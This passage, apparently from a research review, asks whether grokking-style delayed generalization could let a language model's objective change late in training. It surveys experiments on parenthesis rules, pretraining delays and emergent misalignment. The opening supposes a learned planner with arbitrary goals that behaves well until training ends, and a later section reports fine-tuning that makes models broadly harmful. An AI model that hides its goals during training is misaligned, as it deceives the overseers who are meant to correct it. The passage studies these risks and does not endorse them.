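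For example, suppose each memorized situation takes 20 bits, the planner takes 50,000, and describing where to use it takes 2,000. The planner takes fewer bits than memorization once it covers more than 2,600 situations. This threshold resembles the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, with bits in place of weight norm.

In this story, training keeps the planner only because its choices match the memorized ones, so its goals in other situations are arbitrary. Orthonormal adds that a large network may be grokking many things at once, so a planner could appear without a visible plateau or jump. A planner much better than what it replaced might have enough spare capacity to recognize how training selects it, and behave well until training ended.

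The commenter LawrenceC replied that grokking doesn't provide a mechanism for this, because the settings that produce it differ materially from those used to train language models. LawrenceC sees grokking as a hint of a more general pattern: simple solutions that generalize often exist but work only when many parts of a network are coordinated, and weight decay or noise favours these solutions once there is enough data.

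Even if this reply is correct, a planner could still develop late in training, since a planner also needs many parts to work together. But the post doesn't show that planning is the simplest way to do well on realistic tasks, and its main evidence for a large jump in ability is an analogy with human evolution. Pressure toward simplicity also does little to determine which planner training produces when the possible planners have goals that are about equally simple and lead to the same behaviour in training.

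Another commenter asked why test error sometimes falls, rises and falls again (double descent) if grokking happens all the time. The commenter suggested that memorized examples are all about equally hard to learn, while general patterns range from very easy to very hard. A network would then learn the easy patterns first, memorize for a while, and find the hard patterns last. If so, a network could learn a planner before or after the memorizing phase, depending on how hard the planner is to find.

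Grokking may be weak evidence about the objective a network ends up with. Researchers can remove the delay in generalization from arithmetic tasks, and image networks with well-chosen settings normally generalize from the start. Grokking may therefore result from moderately bad settings, which the developers of an advanced system would have good reason to avoid. Memorization is also an extreme case, because a lookup table gives no answers for new inputs, whereas the question about objectives is which of several generalizations a network has learned.

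The first point is a good reason not to expect million-step plateaus in practice. But developers can find and remove a delay only if they can measure it, as they can with held-out accuracy in arithmetic. If two objectives score equally well on every available test, there is no particular reason to expect that tuning the settings for better scores will make the network switch from one to the other before training stops.

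### Tasks with more than one right answer

Modular addition has one correct way to extend the training data, and researchers know all the held-out answers. An objective may have many possible extensions, and nobody may be able to label the situations where they differ. Experiments on strings of parentheses come closer to this case. A network can learn to accept strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or only strings whose parentheses nest properly. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((", but only the counting rule accepts ")(". If the training data contain no strings like ")(", both rules fit the data perfectly.

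*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024) trained networks in this kind of setting. LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, consistently learned the nesting rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on the random seed and the training settings. So on a task with two good extensions, some architectures don't show the uniform outcome that makes grokking look like evidence for low path dependence. But the posterior for a transformer might be divided between the rules, so the variation isn't evidence against posterior sampling.

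*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested whether a network's internals can predict which rule it will apply to strings where the rules disagree. All the networks had perfect accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind. Those whose attention followed the nesting structure on familiar strings were likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. This was true even when removing the attention pattern showed that the network didn't rely on it to carry out the rule.

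An internal sign can thus predict a computation without being part of it. But the researchers could identify the sign only because they had many networks and knew which rule each one followed. Doing the same for objectives would require many networks whose objectives are already known.

### Delayed generalization in language models

Language models also differ from grokking networks in that they see most of their text only once or a few times during pretraining, the main stage of their training. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay between memorization and generalization under these conditions. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training text as memorized from the step at which its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalization,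 they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on standard benchmarks.

Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and code than for the other two areas. Li and colleagues also matched groups of training texts with groups of similar test questions. Scores on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking because different kinds of data go through it at different times.

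"Memorized" has a weaker meaning here than in modular arithmetic. As Li and colleagues point out, the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen that text, which already requires some generalization. The jumps also look sharp partly because they grouped the test questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly. The study is evidence of a delay between predicting text well and doing well on related tasks, but it doesn't show that the model switched from a lookup table to a rule.

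In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to the original one. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and measured how often each model scored a grammatical sentence higher than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" against "Raymond is selling this sketches". They divided the pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

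In the 60-million-parameter models, accuracy on pairs with a familiar phrase reached 80 percent between 100 and 900 steps before accuracy on the other pairs did. Dividing the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes didn't reproduce the delay. Training loss fell smoothly throughout and didn't show when the model learned each kind of grammar.

The result covers 5 of the 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in the benchmark. Muckatira and colleagues excluded many kinds, including 19 that the models learned too early and 27 that they never learned well enough. A sixth eligible kind showed no delay. Familiar phrases also tend to contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner, and random divisions don't control for word frequency. The longest delay is far shorter than the plateau in the original grokking run.

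These delays could become longer if developers repeat their data more often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers grokking relevant to language models because high-quality human text is running out. If training continues for many more steps on the same text, it will more closely resemble the experiments in which researchers first saw grokking. Even then, delayed progress in grammar or mathematics wouldn't show that objectives also change late, since both studies measured abilities rather than objectives.

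### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, provides evidence about something closer to an objective. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Examples of bad financial advice, for instance, are consistent with both a model that gives bad advice only about money and one that is harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) presents the phenomenon as a case study of how the biases of training shape generalization. As the title indicates, the broad change is easier to produce.

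Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the change comes with a sharp transition inside the model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust this is. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model judged the answers.

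Misalignment rose sharply when the model first trained on risky advice. It fell after only 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. This apparent resistance came largely from the length of the answers rather than the model's training history. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

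Emergent misalignment also differs from grokking in its cause. The model's behaviour changes because it is trained on new data, whereas a network on a grokking plateau changes while training on the same data, which it already fits. The emergent misalignment experiments show that a narrow dataset can change a model's general behaviour, but not that one objective can replace another when both fit the data equally well.

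### Can training data give a warning?

Some internal measure might reveal a change that training behaviour doesn't. Li and colleagues propose one for models like OLMoE, which send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. They recorded the sequence of experts that each training text used and counted the edits needed to turn one text's sequence into another's. The sequences were similar early in training, became more different as the model memorized texts, and then grew more similar again while the loss stayed flat. The compressed size of DeMoss and colleagues' networks similarly rose and then fell.

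Across checkpoints, the correlation between this distance and benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas. The correlation between training loss and accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. The distance is easy to use during training because it needs no test questions. But each correlation rests on at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and almost any quantity that moved steadily in one direction during that period would correlate strongly with accuracy. The results therefore show that the distance tracks an improvement already under way, but leave open whether it could predict one.

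In Rao and colleagues' experiments, two such signals did not reliably show when the model's behaviour would change. The first was a sudden turn in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, measured by comparing the five steps before each point with the five steps after it. A turn appeared around step 200 of the first round of risky advice, but not in the later rounds. The second was a clear spike in gradient size, which Turner and colleagues had reported but Rao and colleagues did not find.

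Other measures have done better on small networks, including the local learning coefficient and the disagreement between sampled networks, which Qchohi and Rossi tracked. Researchers could interpret these measures because they could compare them with the held-out answers. In a network with an unknown objective, a fall in complexity or disagreement might show that one computation was replacing another, but it wouldn't identify the new objective.
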